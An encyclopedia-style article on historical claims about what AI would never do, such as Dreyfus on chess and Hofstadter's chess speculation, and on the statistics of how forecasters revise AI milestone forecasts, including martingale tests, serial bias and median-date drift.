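# Claims about what AI will not do, and how forecasters revised them

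## What counts as a claim, a forecast and a revision

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make computers do things for which people need intelligence. For as long as researchers have worked on it, people, including some of those researchers, have listed things it would not achieve, such as winning at chess or Go, understanding sentences, writing software or proving new theorems. A *negative claim* is a statement that AI will never do a given thing, or will not do it by some date or with some method. Many negative claims turned out wrong, and often somebody then named a harder thing that AI would still not do. Forecasters who put numbers on the same questions have also revised their numbers. It is an open question whether someone who knew the earlier changes could have predicted the later ones.

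People made claims about what machines would never do before the name "artificial intelligence" existed. Alan Turing (1950) described arguments in which someone accepts everything machines have achieved so far but adds that "you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X included enjoying strawberries and cream, using words properly and doing something really new. Turing thought that most people reached such claims by induction, because they had seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other, and assumed that all machines must be like this. This plausibly explains how people go wrong, but it doesn't show that any particular claim is false, and only some of the claims can be checked.

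### Never, not by then, not like this

Suppose that in 2015 a crossword editor says no AI will ever set a cryptic crossword good enough for a national newspaper to print. One printed puzzle would refute the claim, but repeated failures can't prove it, because an AI may still succeed later. Only a proof of impossibility could do that, and such proofs exist for a few tasks but not for setting crosswords. Turing described yes-or-no questions about machines that a given machine must answer wrongly or not at all, but he pointed out that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits.

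Suppose instead that the editor says no AI will do it before the end of 2025. A puzzle printed in 2023 would prove the editor wrong. If none is printed by the end of 2025, the editor was right, even if a program succeeds the following February. Of the three forms, only a dated claim is certain to turn out true or false by a known day, so it is by far the easiest to score.

The editor might also say that no program will do it if all it has learned is to predict text. Only a success with that method would count against this claim. If the winning program relied on a hand-built table of anagrams and synonyms, the claim still stands. Somebody therefore has to say beforehand what the method includes, such as whether a text predictor that may look words up in a dictionary still qualifies. If the editor decides this after seeing the winner, no result can prove the claim wrong. Listeners also tend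 to hear "not with this method" as "never", and then blame the speaker for a prediction the speaker didn't make.

One extra word can make any of these claims impossible to test. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing quotes, would accept that machine equals brain only if a machine wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". No sonnet, however good, could show that this condition was met. Jefferson's claim is therefore not a forecast, though it may be a serious position about consciousness. Turing suspected that many of the "never X" arguments were disguised forms of this one.

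### Questions with an answer

A forecast gives a probability or a date. If an editor says "10% by the end of 2025", others can score the forecast, whereas "not by 2025" could mean a 1% chance or a 30% chance. People with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions, are called *superforecasters*. Any human forecaster can be compared with a *trend baseline*, a mechanical forecast that continues the recent trend.

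Forecasters predict when a *milestone* will be reached. A milestone is a described achievement that can be dated, such as beating the world champion at Go. *Resolution criteria* are the rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether it has been reached. For the crossword, they would have to specify which newspapers count and how far a human may tidy up the clues. Such details can move a forecast by decades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) was 2047. HLMI means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the same survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Anyone who confuses the two questions could mistake the 69-year gap for a revision.

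A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems. A benchmark score makes a convenient milestone because the rules are already set. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that systems score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Test questions also leak into the data used to train AI systems. One measure with no maximum score is the *time horizon*, which is the length of software task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task.

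### Four ways a line can move

Suppose that in 2023 a newspaper prints a crossword written by a program. Outsiders may see the editor's next step as "moving the goalposts", a phrase that covers at least four different things.

The editor may concede that the old claim failed and make a new, untested one, for instance that no AI will set a good puzzle every week for a year. This is not dishonest, but after five such replacements a listener may reasonably give the sixth less weight.

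Or perhaps the editor had never made a flat claim, but had given the milestone a 10% chance and raised it to 60% in 2022 after seeing programs write decent clues. The achievement, the deadline and the rules stayed the same. Only the probability changed, for a reason the editor could name. Forecasters are supposed to do this, and one who stuck to 10% for the sake of consistency would be worse at the job.

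*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) defines the *AI effect* as the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, and to reclassify the task once a machine succeeds. For example, an editor who sees a machine-written crossword in print might say that crosswords never required wit, only a long word list.

Finally, the program may turn out to have copied its best clues from an archive. In that case the test measured retrieval when it was meant to measure invention, and an editor who now asks for clues that appear in no archive is fixing the test.

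### The AI effect, and how to tell it from a repair

The idea behind the AI effect is easier to trace than the phrase. In his *CV*, the computer scientist Larry Tesler dates a "theorem" to about 1970. It was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He calls it a formulation of what "others have since called" the AI effect, but doesn't say who the others were. Most people know the version that Douglas Hofstadter printed in 1979, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet".

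Tesler's version is about what people are willing to call intelligence, while the misquotation is about what researchers call their field. A field can drop its solved problems for ordinary reasons, without anyone being in denial. The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, gives the example of symbolic mathematics, which moved out of AI and into the study of algorithms once programs could factor polynomials and integrate well. O'Toole's chronology begins in 1971, with a remark credited to Bertram Raphael that AI is a collective name for problems we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer. The popular line that no one calls it AI any more once it works is usually credited to John McCarthy, but it first appears under his name in October 2011, after his death.

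The AI effect in Tesler's sense does not account for every denial that a task needs real intelligence, because some denials come before a machine has done the task. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, holds that they always come afterwards. Krašovec's explanation is that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, and so cannot credit a machine that plainly lacks self-awareness with any intelligence. But Gonçalves recounts that Turing was at first content with chess as a testbed, and that critics in 1949, Jefferson among them, dismissed the game as rule-bound and demanded mastery of language. Machines were nowhere near playing good chess at the time, so the critics did not adopt this view to explain away a machine's victory.

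The psychologists Santoro and Monin come closest to measuring something like this. In four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, some people read an article about advances in AI, while others read about another topic, such as trees, or read nothing. All then rated how essential various traits are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that people think AI lacks, such as having beliefs or a personality. They did not give lower ratings to logic, memory or language, so the experiments did not find the half of Tesler's pattern in which people demote what machines can do. The ratings were also about being human, which is not quite the same as what a test of intelligence should contain.

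Some disputes have no fixed criterion to revise. In 2023, a research team announced that it had seen "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in a new model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reports that both sides of the ensuing dispute largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted. Without resolution criteria, more facts about the model could not settle that disagreement.

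A dated written record would separate most of these cases. It needs to include the exact wording of the claim, the deadline, any restriction on method, the resolution criteria and the probability at the time. Each later change is added as a new entry with its reason, and the old entries stay. The editor has replaced the claim if the record shows it marked as failed with a harder one entered below it, and has updated the forecast if the record shows a new probability for the same question, with evidence.

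Repair and the AI effect are harder to tell apart, since both change the test after a machine has passed it. It helps to check when the complaint first appeared and whether the fault can be shown without pointing to the machine's success. Copied clues in an archive are such a fault, but "It's only a word list" is not unless the editor had ruled out word lists beforehand. Someone making an honest repair should also be willing to write down what would count as a pass next time.

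Turing's test shows why it matters to write the rule down. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it built up a structure intended from the start. Gonçalves concludes that the test had always excluded chatbots scripted to fool the judges, such as the PC Therapist, which won the first three Loebner Prize contests in the 1990s. On that reading, anyone who refused to count the PC Therapist was applying an old rule. But Gonçalves has to piece the rule together from remarks in two separate texts, and a critic could reasonably reply that Turing never stated it as a condition.

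### Revisions, and two kinds of bias

A *revision* is the difference between two successive forecasts of the same quantity by the same source. If the wording of the question changes between the two forecasts, the difference is not a revision, even if headlines call it one.

*Directional bias* means that a forecaster's errors fall mostly on the same side, for example when most of their forecasts predict slower progress than occurs. *Serial bias* means that earlier revisions predict later ones, so the forecaster keeps revising in the same direction. The two are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

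Take a forecaster who estimates, once a month, what percentage of a benchmark the best AI system will solve by the end of the year. The answer turns out to be 80. The six estimates were 60, 62, 64, 62, 60 and 62. Every one was far too low, so the errors all lie on one side. Yet the revisions went up, up, down, down, up. A rise came once before another rise and once before a fall, and the same holds for the falls. Knowing the last revision would not have helped anyone guess the next. This is directional bias without serial bias. (Five revisions are far too few to establish anything about a real forecaster.)

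A colleague's estimates for the same benchmark were 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 and 75. These were also too low, but by the spring an onlooker could have guessed the next one. If that pattern held across many questions, it would be serial bias. The most likely cause is *underreaction*, which means moving a forecast less than the new evidence warrants, so the rest of the move comes later. Serial bias can occur without directional bias. If a forecaster is equally slow to accept good and bad news, their forecasts will be too low when the right estimate is rising and too high when it is falling, and over many questions these errors cancel.

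Several revisions in the same direction do not alone prove serial bias, because the news may have run that way by chance. The test is whether the forecaster could have known better at the time. The economist William Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, held that a forecast should contain all the information available when it is made, including the forecaster's own past revisions. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, had already found that major economic forecasters adjusted their forecasts slowly after shocks, a pattern consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes.

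### What planners stand to lose

Planners need to correct for the two biases differently. If a source's forecasts are always about five years too late but its revisions are unpredictable, a planner can subtract five years. If its revisions have serial bias, the planner should use the direction of past revisions to estimate where the forecast is heading, and plan for that. If the source has neither bias, either adjustment makes the plan worse.

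Sarma and colleagues point out that the median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between two surveys held a year apart. That is longer than many public programmes take from proposal to first results. A single revision can't show serial bias, which only appears over several revisions. Sarma and colleagues also report that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates over about five years. These shifts might be honest responses to surprising news or slow correction of an old mistake, and a planner would act differently in the two cases.

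Sarma and colleagues would rather have planners use forecasts to structure scenarios than treat them as dates to optimise around. A biased median does less harm when forecasts are used this way, and for contingency planning they are probably right. But budgets and training programmes still need a target year. The report also advises governments to set triggers for reassessment, such as when AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own. Such a trigger depends on its resolution criteria. If officials can decide, after a system has finished such a project, that the project wasn't a real test, the reassessment may never happen.

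## How the revisions of an unbiased forecaster behave

An outsider rarely knows everything that a forecaster knew, so the size of any one revision is hard to judge. A series of revisions is easier to judge, because if a forecaster uses evidence well, today's probability equals the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, illustrates the rule with someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a distant future model, will be "scary smart". This person will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. The right figure today is therefore 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. Someone who says 10% today, while fully expecting to say 50% after seeing the model, is putting off a revision they could make now.

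### Where the rule comes from

Let *X* stand for the outcome, so that *X* is 1 if the milestone arrives by the deadline and 0 if it doesn't. Write *p*₀ for today's probability, *p*₁ for tomorrow's, and E[…] for the average over everything that may happen, as the forecaster sees it today. A probability is simply the average of *X*, so *p*₀ = E[*X*]. Tomorrow's probability is also an average of *X*, but only over the futures that fit tomorrow's news. Averaging again, over all the news that might come, brings every future back in with its original weight. The result is today's probability:

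E[*p*₁] = *p*₀

Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a *martingale*.

The revision, *r*₁ = *p*₁ − *p*₀, must average zero given anything the forecaster knows today, including the size of the last revision. If the forecaster tended to go up another three points after every ten-point rise, they could see that pattern and should have gone up thirteen in the first place. An unbiased forecaster's earlier revisions therefore don't help predict the next one.

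The rule restricts only the average revision. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a person who is 99% sure who won an election is about to open the newspaper. There is a 99% chance that their probability will rise by one percentage point and a 1% chance that it will drop by 99. The direction of the revision is almost certain, even though the average revision is zero.

### Ten years of waiting

The same thing can happen slowly. Suppose a forecaster thinks two kinds of world are equally likely. In the fast world a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving each year, and in the slow world it has a 2% chance. The chance of arrival within ten years is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89.3% in the fast world and 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3% in the slow one. The forecaster doesn't know which world this is, so the right forecast is the average, 53.8%.

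A year passes without the milestone arriving. Uneventful years are more common in the slow world, so the weight on the fast world should fall from 50% to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.98) = 44.9%. There are also only nine years left before the deadline. Together, these changes lower the probability of arrival by the deadline to 48.1%.

The milestone also had an 11% chance (the average of 20% and 2%) of arriving during that first year, which would have raised the forecaster's probability to 100%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 0.11 × 100% + 0.89 × 48.1% = 53.8%, the forecaster's original probability.

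If the wait goes on, the forecaster's next four figures are 42.2%, 36.4%, 30.6% and 24.9%, each between five and six points lower than the last. The chance of seeing at least eight falls in a row is 51%, so such a run is not unusual. Every one of these revisions is exactly the right size, because the falls are balanced by the possibility of a large upward jump, which could have come in any year but didn't. Someone who saw only the record might wrongly think that the forecaster had been reluctant to admit how slow things were and had revised too gradually.

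An unbiased forecaster can therefore make a long run of revisions in the same direction, but the direction matters. In this example the forecasts move towards later dates only because time passes without the milestone being reached. That can't explain why the surveys, markets and computing-power models that Sarma and colleagues describe have moved towards earlier dates.

An unbiased forecaster's probability can also rise many times in a row if something might have stopped the milestone and keeps failing to appear. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe before polling day. If he has an even chance of avoiding one, each day without a gaffe raises his chance of winning a little, and half the time it rises from 50% to 100% without ever falling. A comment on Carlsmith's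 essay applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that someone who expects progress to stall should raise their probability each year that it doesn't.

Forecasters whose dates keep moving earlier could use this defence. To support it, they would need to have said beforehand what might stall progress and how likely they thought a stall was.

### Three tests and the data they need

**Does one revision predict the next?** Messina, Sinclair and Stekler (2014), in *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?*, restate two propositions that Nordhaus proved about forecasters who use their information fully. Their revisions are independent of all their earlier revisions, and so are their final errors. The proposition about revisions leads to a simple regression, which means fitting a straight line through many pairs of successive revisions:

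*r*₂ = *a* + *b* × *r*₁ + *e*

Here *r*₁ is one revision, *r*₂ is the next, and *e* is the part of *r*₂ that the line doesn't explain. The slope *b* measures how much of a revision carries over into the next one. If *b* is 0.3, a rise of ten points tends to be followed by a rise of three. The constant *a* measures steady drift. If a forecaster goes up by exactly five points every month, the drift appears in *a*, because a slope can't be estimated from revisions that never vary. For an unbiased forecaster, estimates of *a* and *b* differ from zero only by chance.

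The test needs at least three successive forecasts of the same event, and preferably such forecasts for many events. Nordhaus contrasts these series with the more common kind, in which each forecast is about a different event. A yearly survey produces suitable data if it asks for the chance of a milestone by a fixed date, such as the end of 2035, but not if it asks for the chance "within ten years", because that deadline moves every year. The test doesn't require knowing the outcome, so an analyst can run it years before the deadline.

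Nordhaus and Durlauf studied sluggish economic forecasters using about 1,200 adjustments from 1978 to 1982. Nordhaus later ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of them.

**Does the revision predict the error?** Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, wanted to measure how slowly information gets into forecasts. Their regression puts the final error on the left:

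outcome − new forecast = *a* + *b* × (new forecast − old forecast) + *e*

Suppose a forecaster expects AI systems to solve 20% of a benchmark by December. New evidence warrants 40%, but the forecaster moves only to 30%. The revision was ten points, and on average another ten points of error remain, so the slope *b* is 1. A forecaster who covers a share *g* of the warranted distance has a slope of (1 − *g*)/*g*. The slope is zero when the forecaster moves the right distance and negative when they move too far.

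This test needs only two forecasts per event, but it also needs the outcome. An analyst can easily apply it to forecasts about a benchmark that closes in December, but would have to wait a long time to apply it to forecasts about the full automation of labour.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found signs of sluggishness throughout American and international data, among professional forecasters and others. But Messina and colleagues found no significant positive slope, for any variable at any horizon, when they applied the same regression to US Federal Reserve staff forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation, made mostly between 1975 and 2008. The few significant slopes were negative, so in those cases the staff would have done better to revise less.

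The Federal Reserve study also showed how a biased forecaster can pass a test for bias. At horizons of one to four quarters, the staff overestimated growth during recessions, and earlier studies had found that they underestimated it during expansions. These errors partly cancel when an analyst pools all the years, so Messina and colleagues separated recessions from other periods. Someone who underestimates the pace of progress in language models and overestimates it in household robots could pass a pooled test in the same way.

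If half of a panel hears some news in January and the other half in February, the panel's average forecast moves twice in the same direction, even if everyone reacts fully on the day they hear it. A positive slope in a survey average is therefore weak evidence that any individual was slow to react. Testing for that requires the individual answers, with names or codes that link each person's forecasts over time.

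**Does the probability move about as much as it should?** Augenblick and Rabin start from the idea that people who change their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain as they do so. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. They measure movement by squaring every change in the probability and adding up the squares. For a question that somebody eventually settles, expected movement equals initial uncertainty:

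E[(*p*₁ − *p*₀)² + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² + …] = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)

Since *p*₁ averages to *p*₀, the expected squared change in one step is E[*p*₁²] − *p*₀². The expected drop in *p*(1 − *p*) is the same, because the linear terms cancel. Adding up all the steps until the question resolves, when *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, proves the equation.

Their example is someone waiting to see whether two coins both land heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16.

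In the example of the fast and slow worlds, initial uncertainty is 0.538 × 0.462 = 0.249. Ten years without the milestone produce total movement of only 0.029, about an eighth of that. If the milestone arrives in the tenth year, after nine small falls, the movement is 0.94. The average over all possible histories is 0.249, equal to the initial uncertainty, as it should be. But there is a 46% chance that the milestone doesn't arrive in the ten years, and an analyst who had only that record might wrongly conclude that the forecaster had barely reacted to anything.

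Augenblick and Rabin prove that a forecaster's record on a single question can never show that they moved too little. Too much movement is easier to detect, because an unbiased forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of movement above 2.69 on one question. Even for twenty questions that start at 50%, their most cautious bounds set no lower limit on total movement. For 200 such questions, an unbiased forecaster's total movement should average 50 and has a 95% chance of falling between 14.6 and 85.4.

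In practice they prefer a less cautious version, which compares average movement with the average drop in uncertainty across many independent records. As a rule of thumb, it needs total movement of at least 3, or about a dozen settled questions that started near 50%. It works between any two dates, so the questions need not have closed, but it requires a probability for the same yes-or-no question at each date. Careless reporting inflates the result, though rounding to the nearest 5% makes little difference.

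When Augenblick and Rabin ran this version on more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement than the drop in uncertainty justified. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) found a far larger excess in a representative survey of what people expect to earn, where the average movement was more than five times the average reduction in uncertainty. People in both studies changed their minds too much, the opposite of what Nordhaus found in economists, so we can't assume that people forecasting AI will revise too slowly.

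The movement test is also a rather poor way to check whether people keep moving towards "sooner", because it measures whether a forecaster tends to drift back towards 50% or away from it. Someone who always went from 50% to 75% would pass, despite being obviously biased. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at finding drift towards one answer. The simplest is to choose a direction beforehand and check whether the average revision in that direction is zero.

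### Median dates follow different rules

Most people encounter AI forecasts as dates. The date is usually a median, the year by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance. The martingale rule doesn't apply to medians. It holds for a probability because a probability is an average, so averaging the revised probabilities over all the possible news gives back the original figure. The average of the revised medians generally differs from the original median.

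In the example of the two worlds, the median is year 9. Suppose the forecaster will learn tomorrow which world this is. The median will then become year 4 in the fast world or year 35 in the slow one. These outcomes are equally likely, so tomorrow's median will be year 19.5 on average. The forecaster can expect the median to move later by more than ten years on average, but has no reason to change it now, because year 9 is the correct median today. The chance of arrival within ten years will become either 89.3% or 18.3%. These average to today's 53.8%, so the rule holds for the probability.

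Here is how both figures change if nothing arrives:

| Years without arrival | Chance of arrival by year 10 | Median arrival year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 9 |
| 1 | 48.1% | 11 |
| 2 | 42.2% | 14 |
| 3 | 36.4% | 18 |
| 4 | 30.6% | 21 |
| 5 | 24.9% | 25 |

In five years, the forecaster's median has moved sixteen years later. The forecaster has only gone from thinking that the milestone will probably arrive within ten years to giving that a one-in-four chance. A newspaper would probably report this as a collapse of confidence, or as a sign that the milestone keeps getting further away.

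Medians can also drift earlier without any mistake by the forecaster. If someone gives a 60% chance that a milestone will arrive in 2060 and a 40% chance that it will arrive in 2030, their median is 2060. News that settles the matter has a 60% chance of leaving the median at 2060 and a 40% chance of moving it to 2030. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 2048, so the expected revision is twelve years earlier.

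The *mean* date, which averages the possible dates by their probability, does follow the rule. In the two-worlds example it starts at 27.5 years and rises to 30.8 after a year without arrival, but the 11% chance of arrival in that year offsets the rise. However, a mean depends heavily on remote possibilities, and it has no finite value if there is any chance that the milestone never comes. An analyst also can't run the movement test on a series of mean dates alone, because Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could be close to certain in some circumstances. The analyst also needs to know how spread out the forecaster thought the possible dates were.

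Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024) warn of a similar mix-up in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*. They study how uncertain economists say they are, measured by the variance of their forecasts. This variance should shrink as the date being forecast gets closer, so its revisions should be predictable. They show that tests designed for average forecasts don't apply to it.

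A survey that publishes only median dates is hard to test for serial bias. The organisers can easily fix this by also asking for the chance of arrival by two or three given years, and using the same years in every round.

### When many misses are one miss

Suppose a forecaster names twenty AI milestones and nineteen arrive before the forecaster's median dates. If the milestones were independent and each had an even chance of arriving early, the chance of at least nineteen doing so would be about one in 50,000. But perhaps all twenty depended on how quickly computing power got cheaper. In that case, a single mistake about that rate would explain all nineteen early arrivals.

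Errors count as separate observations only to the extent that each could have gone the other way independently of the others. If twenty milestones all depend on whether AI progress is fast or slow overall, they estimate the forecaster's average error about as well as two independent milestones would. Likewise, when a new AI model comes out and a hundred people shift their forecasts in the same week, their revisions all reflect one piece of news. The practical version of the movement test assumes independent records, so entering those people as a hundred records makes the result look far more certain than the data can support.

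The dependence can also make a good forecaster fail. In the first year of the two-worlds example, the average revision is +4.7 points if the world is fast and −4.7 points if it is slow. The forecaster doesn't know which world it is, so their expected revision is zero. But history happens in only one of the worlds, so an analyst who gathers the records afterwards will find that the revisions leaned in one direction.

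Professional economic forecasters make biased errors that can be predicted from their earlier revisions. In *Learning about the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) doubt that inattention is the reason, since professionals follow the data constantly and know them precisely. They suggest that forecasters don't know which model generates the data. In their simulations, people who update exactly as probability theory requires, but have to learn about slow, long-run features of the economy, make all the main mistakes documented in the literature. They show this for forecasts of interest rates and for the US Congressional Budget Office's growth forecasts.

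This is a serious objection to judging forecasters' competence by any of the three tests. It probably applies more strongly to AI than to interest rates, because economists have seen many business cycles while AI forecasters have a single history. But forecasters who learn should eventually work out which model describes the world, and the predictable part of their revisions should then fade. If it remains as large after many rounds of clear evidence, ignorance of the model becomes a less convincing explanation.

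### How far a forecast may climb

An unbiased forecaster can revise in the same direction several times in a row, but there is a limit to how likely a large rise can be, and calculating it doesn't require a regression. Carlsmith points out that nobody should ever think there is more than a 1/*x* chance that their probability will grow *x*-fold. Someone at 10% can't consistently believe they have a 30% chance of reaching 50%, because those cases alone would contribute 15 points to the average of their possible future probabilities, which should equal their current 10%.

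An expert who gives a milestone a 1% chance should therefore be at least 90% sure that their estimate will never reach 10%. For an unbiased forecaster, a rise from 10% to 80% over several years had at most a one-in-eight chance of happening, however small the steps and however sensible each seemed at the time. One such rise is unremarkable. Four would have at most a 1-in-4,096 chance if they were independent, but if the same news drove all four, the limit could be as high as one in eight.

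Carlsmith also argues that people should generally expect evidence to move them towards what they already think is true. Someone who considers an AI catastrophe unlikely should expect to worry less and less as reassuring evidence comes in, so worrying more with every new model is a warning sign.

One exception, which the researcher Katja Grace suggested to Carlsmith, involves a boat on a river. The people in it think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is 8%. They will probably pass the first mile without seeing a sign, which will raise that chance to 10%. They can predict this rise even though they expect to survive, but it is only two points. If their estimate is 50% after the first mile, the missing sign can't explain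 the increase. Either they have learned something else about the waterfall or the 8% was wrong.

In a 2021 report, Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied that, if such systems were built, he would see a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He realised that he didn't expect to feel that calm, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. By his own rule, he should have thought an increase that large less than 50% likely. He allows that new evidence might explain some of the change, but concludes that he was "just wrong".

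The arithmetic is less useful for very small probabilities that people give on the spot. Carlsmith imagines somebody who, when pressed for the chance that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. This change badly violates the rule, but it shows only that the person had no worked-out probability to begin with. The same may be true of experts who told an interviewer that some achievement had "basically zero" chance. It would be unfair to score such a remark as 0.001%, though a listener might reasonably conclude that the expert had not worked out a forecast.

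An expert who said 1% and now sees good reason for 40% should say 40% at once. Moving to 10% this year and 20% next year would look more consistent, but others could have predicted the second step.

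## The public record: games and language

Most people who made well-known claims about what AI would not do gave no probability, so nobody can test their revisions with a regression. But we can check what they said, what reason they gave, and when a machine did what they said it would not. Sometimes only the timing was wrong. The cases where the reason was also wrong are more instructive, because someone who keeps a faulty reason will probably apply it to the next task.

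### Dreyfus on chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent the summer of 1964 at RAND examining such predictions. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reported that no program could yet play even amateur chess. In 1960 a ten-year-old novice had beaten the program written by Simon and two colleagues.

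Dreyfus expected trouble because chess has far too many possible continuations for a program to examine them all. A program therefore needs heuristics, or rules of thumb for ignoring most continuations, and every heuristic tried by then had either thrown out good moves or left too many to examine. A strong player seems to avoid the problem by first noticing that a rook is undefended, or that the opponent "looks weak over here", and only then working through particular moves. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". He thought zeroing in relied on a vague awareness of the whole board that a digital computer couldn't have.

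Dreyfus classed chess and Go as "uncomputable games" in practice, and he thought that programs imitating human judgment of a position were "doomed to failure". He attached no date to these claims, and he accepted that a computer could in principle calculate chess out completely, because the game is finite and has exact rules.

*What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) traces how others soon simplified this. In 1966 the New Yorker reported Dreyfus as holding that computers "can't, and won't" win the world championship, which was true if it meant within Simon's ten years but false if it meant ever. By 1997 Newsweek was reporting that Dreyfus had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old, apparently a garbled version of his remark about the 1960 game. Dreyfus lost to a program, MacHack, in 1967. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*,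 by the MIT researcher Seymour Papert (1968), has a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess", followed by one headed "Nor Can Dreyfus".

Dreyfus went further in his 1972 book, which *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) reprints. He wrote that the chess program MacHack seemed to have reached "saturation", as one would expect given the limitations of digital computers. He also suggested that there could be no "piecemeal breakthrough" to adult performance in any isolated skill, such as game playing. He limited the claim to "presently conceivable techniques", but the claim still fails, because the mathematician Claude Shannon had already described in 1950 the basic method that later won, which was to search ahead and score the resulting positions.

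For some years the record favoured sceptics. The chess master David Levy won a bet that no program would beat him within ten years. But in 1976 and 1977 the program CHESS 4.5 won two tournaments against human players, one of them against experts. Dreyfus called the results unexpected in a 1979 introduction. He now said that masters also recognise similarities to thousands of remembered games. He thought a champion program was possible in principle, but he expected some experts to keep outperforming the best programs wherever expertise rests on experience.

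In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in a six-game match. The next day, on the television programme The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer, the philosopher Daniel Dennett accused Dreyfus of moving the goalposts. Dreyfus replied that he had never said computers couldn't play chess, and had said from the beginning that they could in principle play at world-champion level.

Dreyfus was largely right about the wording. But the method he had accepted in principle in 1965 was calculating out the whole game, which Deep Blue did not do. Shannon had estimated at least 10¹²⁰ possible games. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, a tiny fraction of the total, and scored them by fixed rules. Dreyfus may well have been right about how people play, but he was wrong to think that a machine would need to play the same way to reach that level.

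Martin and Williams point to another method that Dreyfus overlooked. Deep Blue stored 700,000 grandmaster games, and when a position had occurred before, it favoured moves that had worked for strong players. It could therefore use what experts knew without anyone writing that knowledge down as rules. Martin and Williams call this the crucial factor, which is probably too strong, since the stored games helped only until play reached a new position, and from then on the machine had to search.

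Dennett was half right that Dreyfus had moved the goalposts. Dreyfus had gone from calling chess "uncomputable" to saying "everybody knew" computers would eventually win at it. But he had already claimed in the 1965 report that everyday life and natural language are harder for computers than formal games. When Dennett asked for something a robot then being built at MIT would never do, Dreyfus said it wouldn't understand natural language if it worked by symbolic rules, but that a machine that imitated the brain's neurons might. Today's language models are neural networks that learn from examples, so they don't refute his claim about symbolic rules.

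Experts closer to the subject made the same mistake about method. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov described a pawn sacrifice that Deep Blue played in their first match, in 1996. He had thought a computer would never play it, because computers couldn't see the long-term effects of a change in pawn structure. He later learned that the machine had simply calculated far enough ahead to see that it would win the pawn back. After Kasparov won that match, the computer scientist Drew McDermott told students that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players, but it took only about one. He admitted the error in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997).

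### Hofstadter's program that is bored with chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that could only play chess would be able to beat everyone at it. A program that could beat everyone would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside the system one is working in, and that a program with this ability couldn't be confined to chess.

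This claim has no date, so it can't be judged early or late. It links two achievements, and Deep Blue, a champion program that could do nothing else, refuted it. The same assumption was still common in the 1990s. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* remarks that it would be surprising if a machine could beat the greatest player in history and yet be "fundamentally stupid", though IBM's own publicity stressed how limited Deep Blue was.

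Hofstadter gave up the claim in February 1996, when Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov but not yet a match. He told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings.

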